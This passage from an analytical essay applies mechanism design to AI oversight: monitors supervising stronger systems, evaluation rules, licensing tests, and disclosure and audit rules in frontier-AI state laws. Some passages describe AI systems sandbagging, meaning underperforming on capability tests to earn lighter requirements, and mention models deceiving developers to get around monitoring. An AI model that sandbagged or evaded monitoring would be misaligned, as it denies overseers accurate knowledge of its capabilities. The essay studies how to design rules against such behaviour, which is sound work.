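The theory can also produce rules that a designer would be unlikely to include in a family. In another example from the same paper, a weaker AI system monitors a stronger one. The monitor has its own bias and can see the strong system's bias but not θ. Suppose the strong system's bias is 0.3 and the monitor's is 0.1. If the monitor may choose any reward schedule, it picks one that makes the strong system choose θ + 0.1, which suits the monitor and leaves the human with a loss of 0.01.

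Bergemann and colleagues instead give the monitor a menu of schedules, one for each bias it might report. Each schedule exactly cancels the reported bias and prohibits every action outside the range from 0 to 1, except for two extreme ones, such as 1.8 and −0.8. It rewards these so that the strong system prefers an extreme action only if the monitor has misreported. If the monitor reports a bias of 0.2 to get the actions it prefers, the strong system chooses θ + 0.1 when θ is below 0.9 but 1.8 when θ is above 0.9. The monitor's average loss rises from 0.01 to 0.056, so it does better to report honestly, and the strong system then chooses exactly θ. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

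A search over schedules without these extreme actions would never find this rule. The rule is also fragile, because a monitor that honestly mistakes a bias of 0.3 for 0.2 sets off the same jump to 1.8. The human's average loss would then be about 0.08, nearly as much as the 0.09 from leaving the strong system unsupervised.

### When honest reports are not enough

The verification order must be *transitive*. If a strong system can pass for a medium one, and a medium one for a weak one, the strong system must also be able to pass for the weak one. Bergemann and colleagues consider this reasonable, since an agent can withhold evidence of its abilities but not forge it. However, transitivity could fail if evaluators can detect severe but not slight underperformance.

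Suppose a strong system can pass for medium and a medium one for weak, but evaluators would notice a strong system posing as weak. The regulator wants light requirements for weak and medium systems and strict ones for strong systems, and every system prefers light requirements. If systems that test as medium or weak get light requirements, strong systems will underperform slightly to qualify. If only systems that test as weak get them, medium systems will underperform slightly to qualify, and strong ones can't. The second rule achieves the regulator's goal, but only because medium systems misreport. No truthful rule can achieve it, because such a rule would have to grant light requirements to systems that test as medium, and strong systems would then pose as medium.

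Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, showed when the revelation principle holds for participants who cannot make every report. The condition amounts to transitivity, meaning that if one type can pass as a second, and the second can pass as a third, then the first can pass as the third. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, restore the principle by separating the report from the test, so that the designer first asks for the participant's type and then chooses a test. In the example, a medium system would truthfully report that it is medium, and the regulator would then require it to score in the weak range. That is an odd requirement, and the regulator still has to work out which test to give each type.

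The principle can also fail when lies are possible but costly. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart, 2017) gives the example of Pam, who wants to sell Beth a crate of produce. The produce may be fresh, decent or rotten, and Beth wants to accept it unless it is rotten. A sale is worth 20 to Pam. With dyes and scents, she can make rotten produce look decent or decent produce look fresh at a cost of 10, or make rotten produce look fresh at a cost of 30.

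If Beth accepts everything that looks fresh or decent, Pam will spend 10 to disguise a rotten crate and still gain 10. If Beth accepts only what looks fresh, Pam will disguise decent crates but not rotten ones, and Beth gets exactly what she wants. No truthful rule achieves this without payments. With payments, Beth could give Pam 10 for admitting that a crate is rotten, but this might encourage people to bring rotten crates.

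The problem arises because disguising rotten produce as fresh costs more than the two smaller disguises combined. Kephart proves that if a large lie never costs more than the smaller lies that add up to it, a designer who can adjust payments loses nothing by insisting on honesty. It may cost AI developers little to make a slightly unsafe model look safe in tests, but far more to disguise a very unsafe one. A regulator might then do best to set the pass mark above the level of safety it needs and expect developers of acceptable models to inflate their results.

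Kephart points out that a designer can always ask for the type first and then request whatever misleading signal the participant would have sent anyway. This makes honesty possible again in a weak sense, but it doesn't help the designer find a good rule, because the designer still has to work out which signal to request from each type. When lies are costly, the revelation principle can therefore lose its practical advantage, which was to narrow the search.

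### Requirements that no licence can enforce

In Singh and colleagues' model, a regulator uses an entry fee and a choice of licences to deter every non-compliant provider and keep every compliant one. Each licence's value depends on test results. They prove which requirements a regulator can enforce this way.

A provider's type is its *evidence distribution*, the probability of each possible test result. The expected value of a licence is an average weighted by these probabilities, so a provider that switches at random between two models expects the average of what the two would earn. If neither could recover the fee from any licence, a mixture can't either. Whatever licences the regulator offers, the providers they deter therefore form a *convex* set, one that contains every mixture of its members. The set is also closed, meaning that it includes its boundary.

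Conversely, if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex, a standard theorem of geometry guarantees a flat boundary between that set and any compliant provider, and the regulator can turn each such boundary into a licence. Suitable licences therefore exist if and only if the set is closed and convex.

Checklists usually fail this condition. Suppose a model must score above 0.75 on each of two tasks. One model scores 0.95 on the first and 0.65 on the second, and another scores the reverse, so both fail. But a provider that tosses a coin before each question to decide which model answers will score 0.8 on both tasks and pass. Now suppose the fee is 15, and a single model that scores 0.8 on both tasks would earn an average of 20 with some licence. The coin-tossing provider would also earn 20 with that licence. Since this is the average of what the two failing models would earn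 with it, at least one of them would earn 20 or more, which exceeds the fee, and so would enter the market.

This last step assumes that a licence's value depends on a single piece of evidence. Basing it on a whole test works better. With 1,000 questions on each task, a model with an expected score of 65% has almost no chance of reaching 75%, so a licence that has value only if the model passes both tasks would deter the two failing models and keep the all-rounder. It would also keep the coin-tossing provider, because its answers have the same distribution as the all-rounder's, however long the test is. No licence based on the answers can separate those two, so searching for better parameters wouldn't help to separate them.

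The regulator can only change the requirement. It could treat every mixture of failing models as failing. But two models that score (0.75, 1) and (1, 0.75) both just fail, and an even mix of them scores 0.875 on each task. A provider would therefore need an average above 0.875 across the two tasks, and an all-rounder with 0.85 on both would have to leave the market. The regulator could instead set a threshold for the average score, which licences can enforce, but both of the original failing models would pass a threshold of 0.75. It could also accept the coin-tossing provider, since its users get the right answer 80% of the time on either task, but that is harder to defend if the failures are dangerous and each model has known weaknesses.

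The analysis also gives the regulator a formula for how accurate its tests must be. If passing a test earns a licence worth 100 and the fee is 15, non-compliant providers will want to enter whenever the test wrongly passes more than 15% of them. A higher fee allows a less accurate test, but it also deters compliant providers who are not confident of passing.

Singh and colleagues tested their licences on a standard set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water. A model trained in the usual way tends to rely on the background, which the regulator wanted to prevent. One provider's model was trained to cope with unusual backgrounds, and that provider's licence grew to the maximum of 250 as results came in. The provider of the ordinary model could not recover its fee of 15. This was an easy test, because the regulator had used an ordinary model to define non-compliance.

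### Searching among truthful rules

A designer can also combine the two approaches by using a computer to search only among truthful rules. Conitzer and Sandholm's linear program did this for finite lists of types. For values that can lie anywhere in a range, researchers now often use neural networks. The best-known design, RegretNet, takes the bidders' reported values and computes who gets which items and what they pay. Training rewards revenue and penalises regret, which is the most an honest bidder could have gained by misreporting.

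This makes the auction only approximately truthful, and it is hard to tell how close the approximation is. To measure regret, a program has to find each bidder's best lie. With ten items, a lie consists of ten numbers, and the program usually starts from random guesses and improves them step by step. If it misses the best lie, the auction looks more truthful than it is.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that tests routinely underestimate regret when their search for profitable lies is too weak. In auctions with three bidders and ten items, the network RegretFormer had a measured regret of 0.005 with its own search settings and 0.144, 28 times as high, with another network's settings. For another network, ALGnet, increasing the search from 100 to 2,000 improvement steps raised measured regret 33-fold. With five bidders, the most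 thorough search took 217 hours.

You and colleagues propose looking for the best lie about each item separately, which is much faster. The largest gain from any single-item lie is a lower bound on regret, and the single-item lies are good starting points for finding better ones. But failing to find a better lie doesn't prove that none exists. A regulator that used a rule trained this way would have to worry that developers with more computing power could find lies its own search had missed.

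Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, obtain exact truthfulness for single-item auctions. Honesty is a dominant strategy in such an auction if raising a winning bid never makes it lose and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. The first condition is difficult to meet when bidders' values are correlated. A natural rule gives the item to whichever bidder adds most to expected revenue, but a bidder can then lose by bidding higher.

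The method trains a very small neural network to imitate the natural rule. The network is too simple to copy the rule's small irregularities, so it often learns a version in which raising a winning bid never makes it lose. A solver then either proves that this holds for every possible bid or finds a counterexample, which is used for further training. If training still fails, the method repairs the rule by raising the winner's price where necessary. In the main comparison, average revenue was 0.26% below an upper bound that no truthful auction can reach. The best alternative, a version of RegretNet made exactly truthful by the same techniques, was 2.7% below it. The proof step works only for tiny networks, and the method covers only auctions of one item, or of several identical items when each bidder wants just one.

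Menus offer another way to guarantee truthfulness. The mechanism uses the other participants' reports to set a menu of outcomes and prices for each participant, then selects the best option according to that participant's own report. A participant can't change its own menu by lying, so a lie can't get it an option it likes better. The difficulty is preventing two participants from choosing the same item, which GemNet (2024) does by adjusting the prices after training. *MenuNet* (2026) uses menus to match participants in markets with flexible quotas. According to *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026), recent work extends menu-based designs to auctions with very many possible bundles.

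With a single developer, the regulator only needs to offer a menu. The flaw rule is a menu with two options, repairing the flaw first or releasing the model at the risk of an audit. In its truthful version, the regulator picks whichever option is better for the developer. A search over the audit rate and the fine is therefore effectively a search over truthful mechanisms, although it covers only menus of this form. The two approaches differ more when developers affect each other, for example by competing for one audit team's attention. Each developer's menu would then have to depend on the others' reports for honesty to be a dominant strategy.

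### What these models leave out

A designer who prefers to search over simple rules can reply that these results come from highly simplified settings. Bergemann and colleagues call their applications "deliberately stylized". In the sandbagging model, an action is a single number, bias is a known function of capability, and testing is free. No regulator knows such a function for real AI systems, and good capability tests take time and money.

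The framework is also static, whereas a real AI system may change after its first evaluation, and a regulator may revise the system's permissions in response to its behaviour. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the framework to changing types and to permissions that depend on past behaviour, and proves a revelation principle for this case too. Tian also finds that learning an agent's type would not generally solve the designer's problem, because the agent's actions may still be hidden. But the explicit formulas again require simple payoffs, such as quadratic ones.

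Singh and colleagues' licences are also hard to use. The full set of suitable licences is infinite, and each provider would have to find one that is profitable for its own evidence distribution. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult in practice and suggest building licences from statistical tests instead. Some of those tests require the regulator to find the non-compliant distribution that most resembles the provider's.

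Finding the best truthful mechanism can also take too much computation. Bergemann and colleagues give a linear program that efficiently checks whether agents would follow a given policy, but they have no general fast method for finding the best policy. Suppose a system's type consists of six capabilities, each at one of ten levels, and the system can understate any of them but exaggerate none. Then there are a million types and about 28 billion lies to deter. The linear program needs at least one variable for each lie, and it leaves out the cost of the tests that would measure the six capabilities.

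## A disclosure rule for AI developers, designed by search

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The laws require certain documents from developers, a prompt report after a serious incident and, in Illinois, an annual audit. They are indirect mechanisms because they don't require developers to disclose everything they know. Each law contains numbers that legislators could have set differently.

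### The numbers in three state laws

California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53*, or SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025), and New York's is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). New York's governor signed the current version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which goes further than the other two by requiring independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

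The main duties fall on *large frontier developers*. In California and New York, these are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any risk assessments of models they use internally. They must also report *critical safety incidents*, most of which involve death or injury.

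The table gives the main numbers. The Illinois revenue threshold comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The reporting deadline comes from *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*, and the maximum fine from *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Both of these describe the bill shortly before the governor signed it.

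| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million per violation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

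California and New York shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York can also charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it operates without filing a statement of its owners and contacts. Both states also require smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to report.

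A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. If reporting an incident would cost the developer more than the fine, a first fine would not be enough to make it report, even if it were sure to be caught. Lawsuits under other laws and damage to its reputation may matter more than the fine.

The laws also affect how much a developer can lose by reporting an incident. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a developer can inform the state without automatically informing its customers and rivals.

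None of the three laws sets an audit rate like the one in the flaw rule. California may learn of a concealed incident from a member of the public or from an employee, whom the law protects from retaliation. New York also accepts reports from the public, but its law doesn't protect whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois requires an annual audit, starting in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days, and that the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. Even with an annual audit, detection isn't certain, because an auditor can miss a flaw that the developer has concealed.

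### What outside evaluators may publish

Agreements between AI companies and outside evaluators also have adjustable terms. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access. METR publishes its own results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto them, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

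METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether any findings depended heavily on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't judge for themselves whether it was alarming.

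The two state statutes have similar redaction rules. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe and justify what it removed, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with six people working inside OpenAI. Apollo also has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

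OpenAI and Apollo soon disagreed about the scope of access. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a conclusion. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. A term that the two sides interpret differently is harder for a computer to search over than the length of a delay or the number of evaluators.

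### How legislators chose the numbers

Legislators and governors bargained over the numbers in the state laws. The New York Law Journal (2025) reports that New York's governor negotiated the reporting deadline and the fines, among other main provisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million, down from $10 million, and the maximum for each later one to $3 million, down from $30 million. They also replaced a threshold based on computing power with California's revenue threshold.

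California's bill changed in similar ways. A California State Assembly analysis lists a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a version that delayed annual audits until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't require audits.

Nothing in this history suggests that anyone chose the numbers by black-box search. It seems unlikely that any other regulator has used it for a disclosure rule. In their 2025 survey of automated mechanism design, Curry, Fan and colleagues knew of no very general automated method running a mechanism as important as Yahoo's advertising auctions.

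Some academic proposals state which numbers a designer may adjust. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people affected by an AI agent pay to support or oppose its operation. For each side, the rule adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total, so many small contributions count for more than a single contribution of the same total. Five supporters who give 4 each count for 100, while one objector who gives 36 counts for only 36. Support must exceed opposition by a set margin for the agent to start, and by a lower margin for it to continue. The difference here is 64, so if the margins were 70 and 50, an agent that was already running could continue, but a stopped one could not restart.

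The designer chooses both margins but not the safety ceiling on the agent's computing power, which depends on separate evaluations. A regulator that uses a search should also decide in advance which numbers the search may not change.

### A model with one number to choose

This model uses invented numbers for illustration. A developer has found a flaw in its AI system. Reporting it would cost the developer c, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and only the developer knows c. If the developer stays silent, the regulator audits it with probability a. An audit always finds the flaw, and the regulator then fines the developer 0.5. A flaw that is neither reported nor found does harm of 2. Auditing at rate a costs the regulator 2a², so each increase in the rate costs more than the last. The regulator chooses a to minimise the average total of harm and audit costs.

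Silence costs the developer 0.5a on average, so it reports if c is at most 0.5a. The share of developers who report is therefore also 0.5a. A flaw does harm if the developer stays silent, which has probability 1 − 0.5a, and the regulator doesn't audit, which has probability 1 − a. The average loss is

2(1 − 0.5a)(1 − a) + 2a² = 2 − 3a + 3a²

The loss is lowest, at 1.25, when a = 0.5. A quarter of developers then report their flaws, audits find another 37.5% of flaws, and the remaining 37.5% do harm.

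The loss leaves out what developers spend on reporting. Including it would lower the best audit rate only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.48. The model also gives every developer the same audit rate whatever the others do. If developers instead shared a fixed number of audits, the same rule could have several equilibria.

### Searching without the formula

Now suppose the designer has a simulator but no formula. For each audit rate that the search tries, the simulator draws developers with random costs and has each choose the cheaper option. It then audits the silent ones at random and adds up the harm and the audit costs. With an unlimited number of simulated developers, five audit rates would give these results:

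| Audit rate | Developers who report | Flaws that do harm | Audit cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 65.6% | 0.125 | 1.4375 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 37.5% | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 15.6% | 1.125 | 1.4375 |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 2 | 2 |

The search would find 0.5 immediately and could then try nearby rates, but it would have trouble ranking these rates with a limited number of simulated developers. Each flaw does harm of either 2 or 0, so the average over 1,000 developers has a standard error of about 0.03. The true loss at an audit rate of 0.45 is 1.2575, only 0.0075 above the minimum. If the simulator drew 1,000 new developers for each rate, it would rank 0.45 ahead of 0.5 about 43% of the time.

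The simulator would need about 136,000 developers per rate to make the difference between the two rates twice its standard error. It would need only about 14,000 if it used the same developers and random numbers for both rates, because much of the noise would cancel out. But the extra precision matters little here, since choosing 0.45 by mistake raises the loss by only 0.6%.

The fine matters much more. If the designer can raise it from 0.5 to 5, the best audit rate falls to 0.2. A developer that stays silent then pays 1 on average, so every developer reports, and the only loss is 0.08 from the audits. A search that could change both the audit rate and the fine would therefore raise the fine to the legal limit. California and New York each cut their maximum fine to a tenth of the original proposal. In this model, a cut of that size raises the lowest possible loss from 0.08 to 1.25.

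### The truthful version

The revelation principle gives a truthful direct mechanism with the same outcomes as the best audit rule. The regulator asks each developer with a flaw to state its cost of reporting, c. A developer that states a cost of 0.25 or less must file a full report. One that states a higher cost doesn't have to file, but it faces a 50% chance of being audited and fined 0.5.

Every developer does best by being honest. A developer with a cost of 0.1 pays 0.1 if it is honest, but an average fine of 0.25 if it exaggerates its cost. One with a cost of 0.6 pays 0.25 on average if it is honest, but 0.6 if it understates its cost and has to file. The loss is still 1.25.

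This version is simple only because the type is a single number. But like the truthful version of the flaw rule, it works only if the regulator keeps its promise to developers that have admitted a flaw.

A real developer's cost of reporting depends on what its AI system does, how hard the flaw is to repair and how customers would react. In the licensing model of Singh and colleagues, a type consists of the probability of every possible pattern of test results. With 40 pass-or-fail tests, a full report would have to give probabilities for about 1.1 trillion patterns. The developer would not know most of them, and trade-secret protections often prevent regulators from demanding the details. Under the audit rule, the developer only has to decide whether reporting would cost it more than 0.25.

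### If reporting costs more than expected

The search relies on the designer's assumption about the cost of reporting. Suppose costs range from 0.25 to 1.25 instead of the assumed 0 to 1. At an audit rate of 0.5, silence costs 0.25 on average, so essentially nobody reports. Audits find half of the flaws, and the loss is 1.5 instead of the predicted 1.25.

A better audit rate alone would hardly help. With the correct costs, the best rate is about 0.58, which reduces the loss only to 1.48. Doubling the fine to 1 and auditing at a rate of 0.56 would reduce it to 1.23. A search that changed only the audit rate could not find this second rule, even with perfect information about costs.

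The regulator could discover the mistake once the rule was in force. If the prediction were right, 40% of the flaws it learned of would come from reports and the rest from audits. The chance of six in a row coming from audits would then be less than 5%, so such a run would suggest that the prediction was wrong. With only a few large developers, however, six flaws might take years to appear.

### Developers who choose not to look

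The model starts after the developer has found the flaw. In reality, the developer also decides how hard to look, and the audit rule can discourage looking. At an audit rate of 0.5, a quarter of developers that have found a flaw report it, at an average cost of 0.125, and the rest expect to pay 0.25 in fines. Finding a flaw therefore costs a developer 0.22 on average. If the fine applies only to flaws the developer knew about, a developer that never looks avoids both this cost and the cost of testing.

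If every developer stopped looking for flaws, the regulator would receive no reports. The loss would be 1.5 if auditors ran their own tests and still found half of the flaws. If auditors only read the developers' test records, they would find nothing, and the loss would be 2.5, which is higher than the loss of 2 with no rule. The search's estimate would still be 1.25, because every developer in the simulator has already found a flaw.

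The state laws create a similar incentive, because the deadline for reporting an incident depends on what the developer knows. In California, it runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. In New York, it can also start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which makes warning signs harder to ignore. Both laws also cover incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and seriously increases the risk of catastrophe. The incentive matters more for these than for deaths and injuries, which are hard to overlook, because a developer may never notice the deception unless it looks for it.

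Both laws partly counteract the incentive. A large developer must explain in its framework how it tests for dangerous capabilities, and the state can fine it for not following the framework. But the developer writes the framework itself, so it can promise less testing.

The regulator could also extend the fine to flaws the developer didn't know about. At an audit rate of 0.5, a developer that doesn't test would expect to pay 0.25 per flaw, compared with 0.22 for one that does. Testing therefore saves only about 0.03 per flaw. If one system in ten has a flaw, testing is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.003 per system.

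A higher fine strengthens whichever incentive the rule creates. With a fine of 5 and an audit rate of 0.2, finding a flaw costs a developer 0.5 on average. If the fine covers only known flaws, the incentive not to look is more than twice as strong as before. If it covers all flaws, looking saves developers 0.5 per flaw, up from 0.03.

To account for this, the simulator has to let developers choose whether to look for flaws. If the fine covers only known flaws, the search will then find that no fine, however large, produces any reports. Even if auditors run their own tests, the regulator's best option is to audit at a rate of 0.5 and accept a loss of 1.5.

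## What is lost when reports are not truthful

At the best audit rate in the previous section's model, three quarters of developers that find a flaw say nothing about it. The truthful version of the rule lets the same flaws through, so insisting on honesty would not by itself make anyone safer. But anyone can take an honest report at face value, and participants can give one without working out a strategy. A designer who gives up truthful reporting must also worry about which equilibrium participants will play and whether they have profitable deviations that the solver never tried. How much these losses matter depends on what can replace truthfulness, and on whether participants in truthful mechanisms tell the truth in practice.

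### Decoding a strategic answer

Under the audit rule, a silent developer may have no flaw or may be hiding one. Suppose one developer in ten has found a flaw and a quarter of those report it. Of every 100 developers, 90 are silent because they have nothing to report and 7.5 are silent despite having found a flaw, so one in 13 silent developers is hiding a flaw. The regulator can work this out because it knows the equilibrium strategy. A customer who takes silence to mean there is no flaw will be wrong one time in 13.

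In auctions, analysts can often recover a bidder's exact value from bids, without knowing the prior distribution of values. *Mechanism Design for Data Science* (Chawla, Hartline and Nekipelov, 2014) assumes that each bid is the best response to the distribution of other bids, which the analyst can see in past data. In a first-price auction with two bidders, let G(b) be the probability that the rival bids below b, and g(b) its density. A bidder with value v who bids b gains (v − b)G(b) on average, which is largest when b satisfies v = b + G(b)/g(b). If past bids are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, G(b)/g(b) equals b, so a bid of 0.3 comes from a bidder with a value of 0.6.

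Later work makes the method easier to use. *Mechanism Redesign* (2017) estimates the revenue of a changed auction directly from past bids, without first recovering the bidders' values. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) does not assume that the analyst knows what the bidders knew, and calculates the best and worst results a new rule could have. A designer with enough data could use such methods to check a search that would otherwise rely on an assumed prior.

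Inference fails when different types take the same action. A seller with a reserve price gets no bids from people who value the item below that price, so it can't learn from its data that a lower reserve would earn more. The audit rule has the same problem, because all developers with costs above 0.25 stay silent. The truthful version would not help much. Developers would have to state their exact cost, but the rule would treat every answer above 0.25 alike, so a developer with a cost of 0.6 would have no reason either to lie or to be accurate.

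Chawla and colleagues suggest giving up a little performance to learn more. A regulator could do this by varying its audit rate from year to year. With a fine of 0.5, developers with costs up to 0.2 report at an audit rate of 0.4, and those with costs up to 0.3 report at a rate of 0.6. The difference in the number of reports shows how many developers have costs between 0.2 and 0.3, although with only a few large developers this could take many years.

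The inferred values are also reliable only if participants respond optimally. In an auction where all 100 bidders pay their bids, win or lose, a bidder with a middling value has almost no chance of winning. Chawla and colleagues doubt that such a bidder would choose its bid carefully enough for anyone to infer its value.

### Who can afford to strategise

Othman and Sandholm value truthfulness because it is fair and simple for human participants and saves software agents from having to compute a strategy. In a second-price auction, a naive bidder that bids its full value does as well as the most sophisticated bidder could, but in a first-price auction it gains nothing.

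People find first-price auctions harder than second-price auctions. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs bids from summary statistics to put published laboratory results on a common scale. People's bids differed from the theoretical ones by about 25% of the average theoretical bid in first-price auctions, compared with 6% in second-price auctions.

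A large AI developer can hire economists and lawyers to find its best response to a disclosure rule, while a small one may have to guess. But the best response can be easy to find even when it isn't a truthful report. The audit rule, for example, requires only one comparison. A designer can limit small developers' disadvantage by searching only among rules whose best responses are easy to work out.

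### Two equilibria under one audit rule

Suppose two developers have found the same flaw in a component they both use, and each knows the other has found it. The audit rate and the fine are both 0.5, as before, so staying silent costs a developer 0.25 on average. Reporting costs each developer between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. A developer that reports when its rival does not also loses 0.3, perhaps because customers switch to the rival.

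If both developers always report, each pays at most 0.2, which is less than 0.25, so neither wants to change. If neither ever reports, a developer that started reporting would pay at least 0.3, so neither wants to change then either. The rule therefore has two equilibria. When both report, the only loss is the cost of audits, which is 0.5 per developer. When neither reports, half of the flaws also do harm of 2, and the loss is 1.5.

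The solver's starting point determines which equilibrium it finds. If the rival reports with probability p, a developer does best to report when its cost is at most 0.3p − 0.05, which happens with probability 1.5p − 0.25 (or 0 if this is negative, and 1 if it exceeds 1). An iterated best-response solver that starts at 60% reporting moves to 65%, 72.5%, 83.75% and then 100%, while one that starts at 40% moves to 35%, 27.5%, 16.25% and then 0%. The solver stays at 50% only if it starts there.

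Vorobeychik and colleagues usually started the solver from truthful play. Here, the solver would start with everyone reporting, so the search would score the rule at 0.5 and miss the other equilibrium, even though real developers might start from a habit of not reporting.

Both developers would also prefer the equilibrium in which everyone reports, but they may not reach it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that players who learn independently, with some randomness, can settle on the *risk-dominant* equilibrium instead of the one with the best payoffs. The risk-dominant equilibrium is roughly the one whose strategy does better against a rival equally likely to play either way. With a penalty of 0.3, a developer with the average reporting cost of 0.1 would be indifferent against such a rival. With a penalty of 0.35, reporting would cost it 0.275,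 so silence would be safer, even though everyone reporting would still be an equilibrium and better for both.

Truthful mechanisms can have the same problem. Suppose the regulator instead asks each developer whether it has the flaw and what reporting would cost, and treats an admission as a report. Honesty is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, but it is also an equilibrium for both developers to deny the flaw, much as in Whitmeyer's example of joint lying. The problem can remain even when honesty is a dominant strategy. In a second-price auction with values between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for one bidder always to bid 1 and the other always to bid 0. The first bidder then gets the item for nothing, even when the other values it more. This equilibrium exists because honest bidding, though never worse than another bid, is sometimes no better.

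Honesty is the only equilibrium if it is strictly better than every alternative, whatever the other developers do. The regulator can achieve this here by raising the fine above 1, because silence then costs more than 0.5 on average and reporting never costs more than 0.5. It could also keep reports confidential, so that customers can't punish the only developer to report. Reporting would then cost at most 0.2, compared with 0.25 for silence. The exemptions from public-records laws in California and New York may help in this way.

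A designer running a search can start the solver from several points and score each rule by the worst equilibrium the solver finds. In this example, the higher fine would then score better.

### Deviations nobody searched for

A solver can compare only the strategies it is given, as the combined strategy in Gatchel and Wellman's advertising auction showed. The base audit model from the previous section has a similar gap. Suppose the regulator announces each audit in advance, and a developer that reports before the auditors arrive avoids the fine. A developer can then wait and report only if it gets an audit notice.

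At an audit rate of 0.5, waiting for a notice halves the average cost for any developer that would have reported straight away, so nobody reports without a notice. Half of the flaws then do harm, and the loss is 1.5 instead of the predicted 1.25. A developer with a reporting cost of 0.25 can save 0.125 by waiting, although the solver would have calculated a regret of zero.

A proof that a mechanism is truthful covers every possible false report, so the designer doesn't have to search for profitable lies. A computed equilibrium lacks this advantage, as do the neural-network auctions that are only approximately truthful. But the proof doesn't cover actions left out of the model, so a truthful version of the audit rule would fail in the same way if developers could change their reports after an audit notice.

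### Guarantees that hold in every equilibrium

When designers can't tell which equilibrium participants will play, they can try to show that none of them is very bad. The *price of anarchy* measures how much worse the worst equilibrium is than the best possible outcome. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) reviews such results for auctions. Every Bayes-Nash equilibrium of a first-price auction achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible average welfare, where welfare is the item's value to whoever gets it.

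A short argument gives a weaker bound of 50%. Suppose the bidder who wants the item most values it at 10. This bidder could always bid 5. If a bid of 5 would win 40% of the time, it would bring the bidder an average gain of 2, so the bidder must gain at least 2 in equilibrium. The other 60% of the time, somebody else bids 5 or more, so the seller earns at least 3 on average. Their total is at least 5, half of the highest possible welfare. If a bid of 5 would win more often, the bidder's guaranteed gain rises and the seller's guaranteed revenue falls by the same amount, so the total is still at least 5. Considering a better-chosen range of alternative bids raises the bound to 63%.

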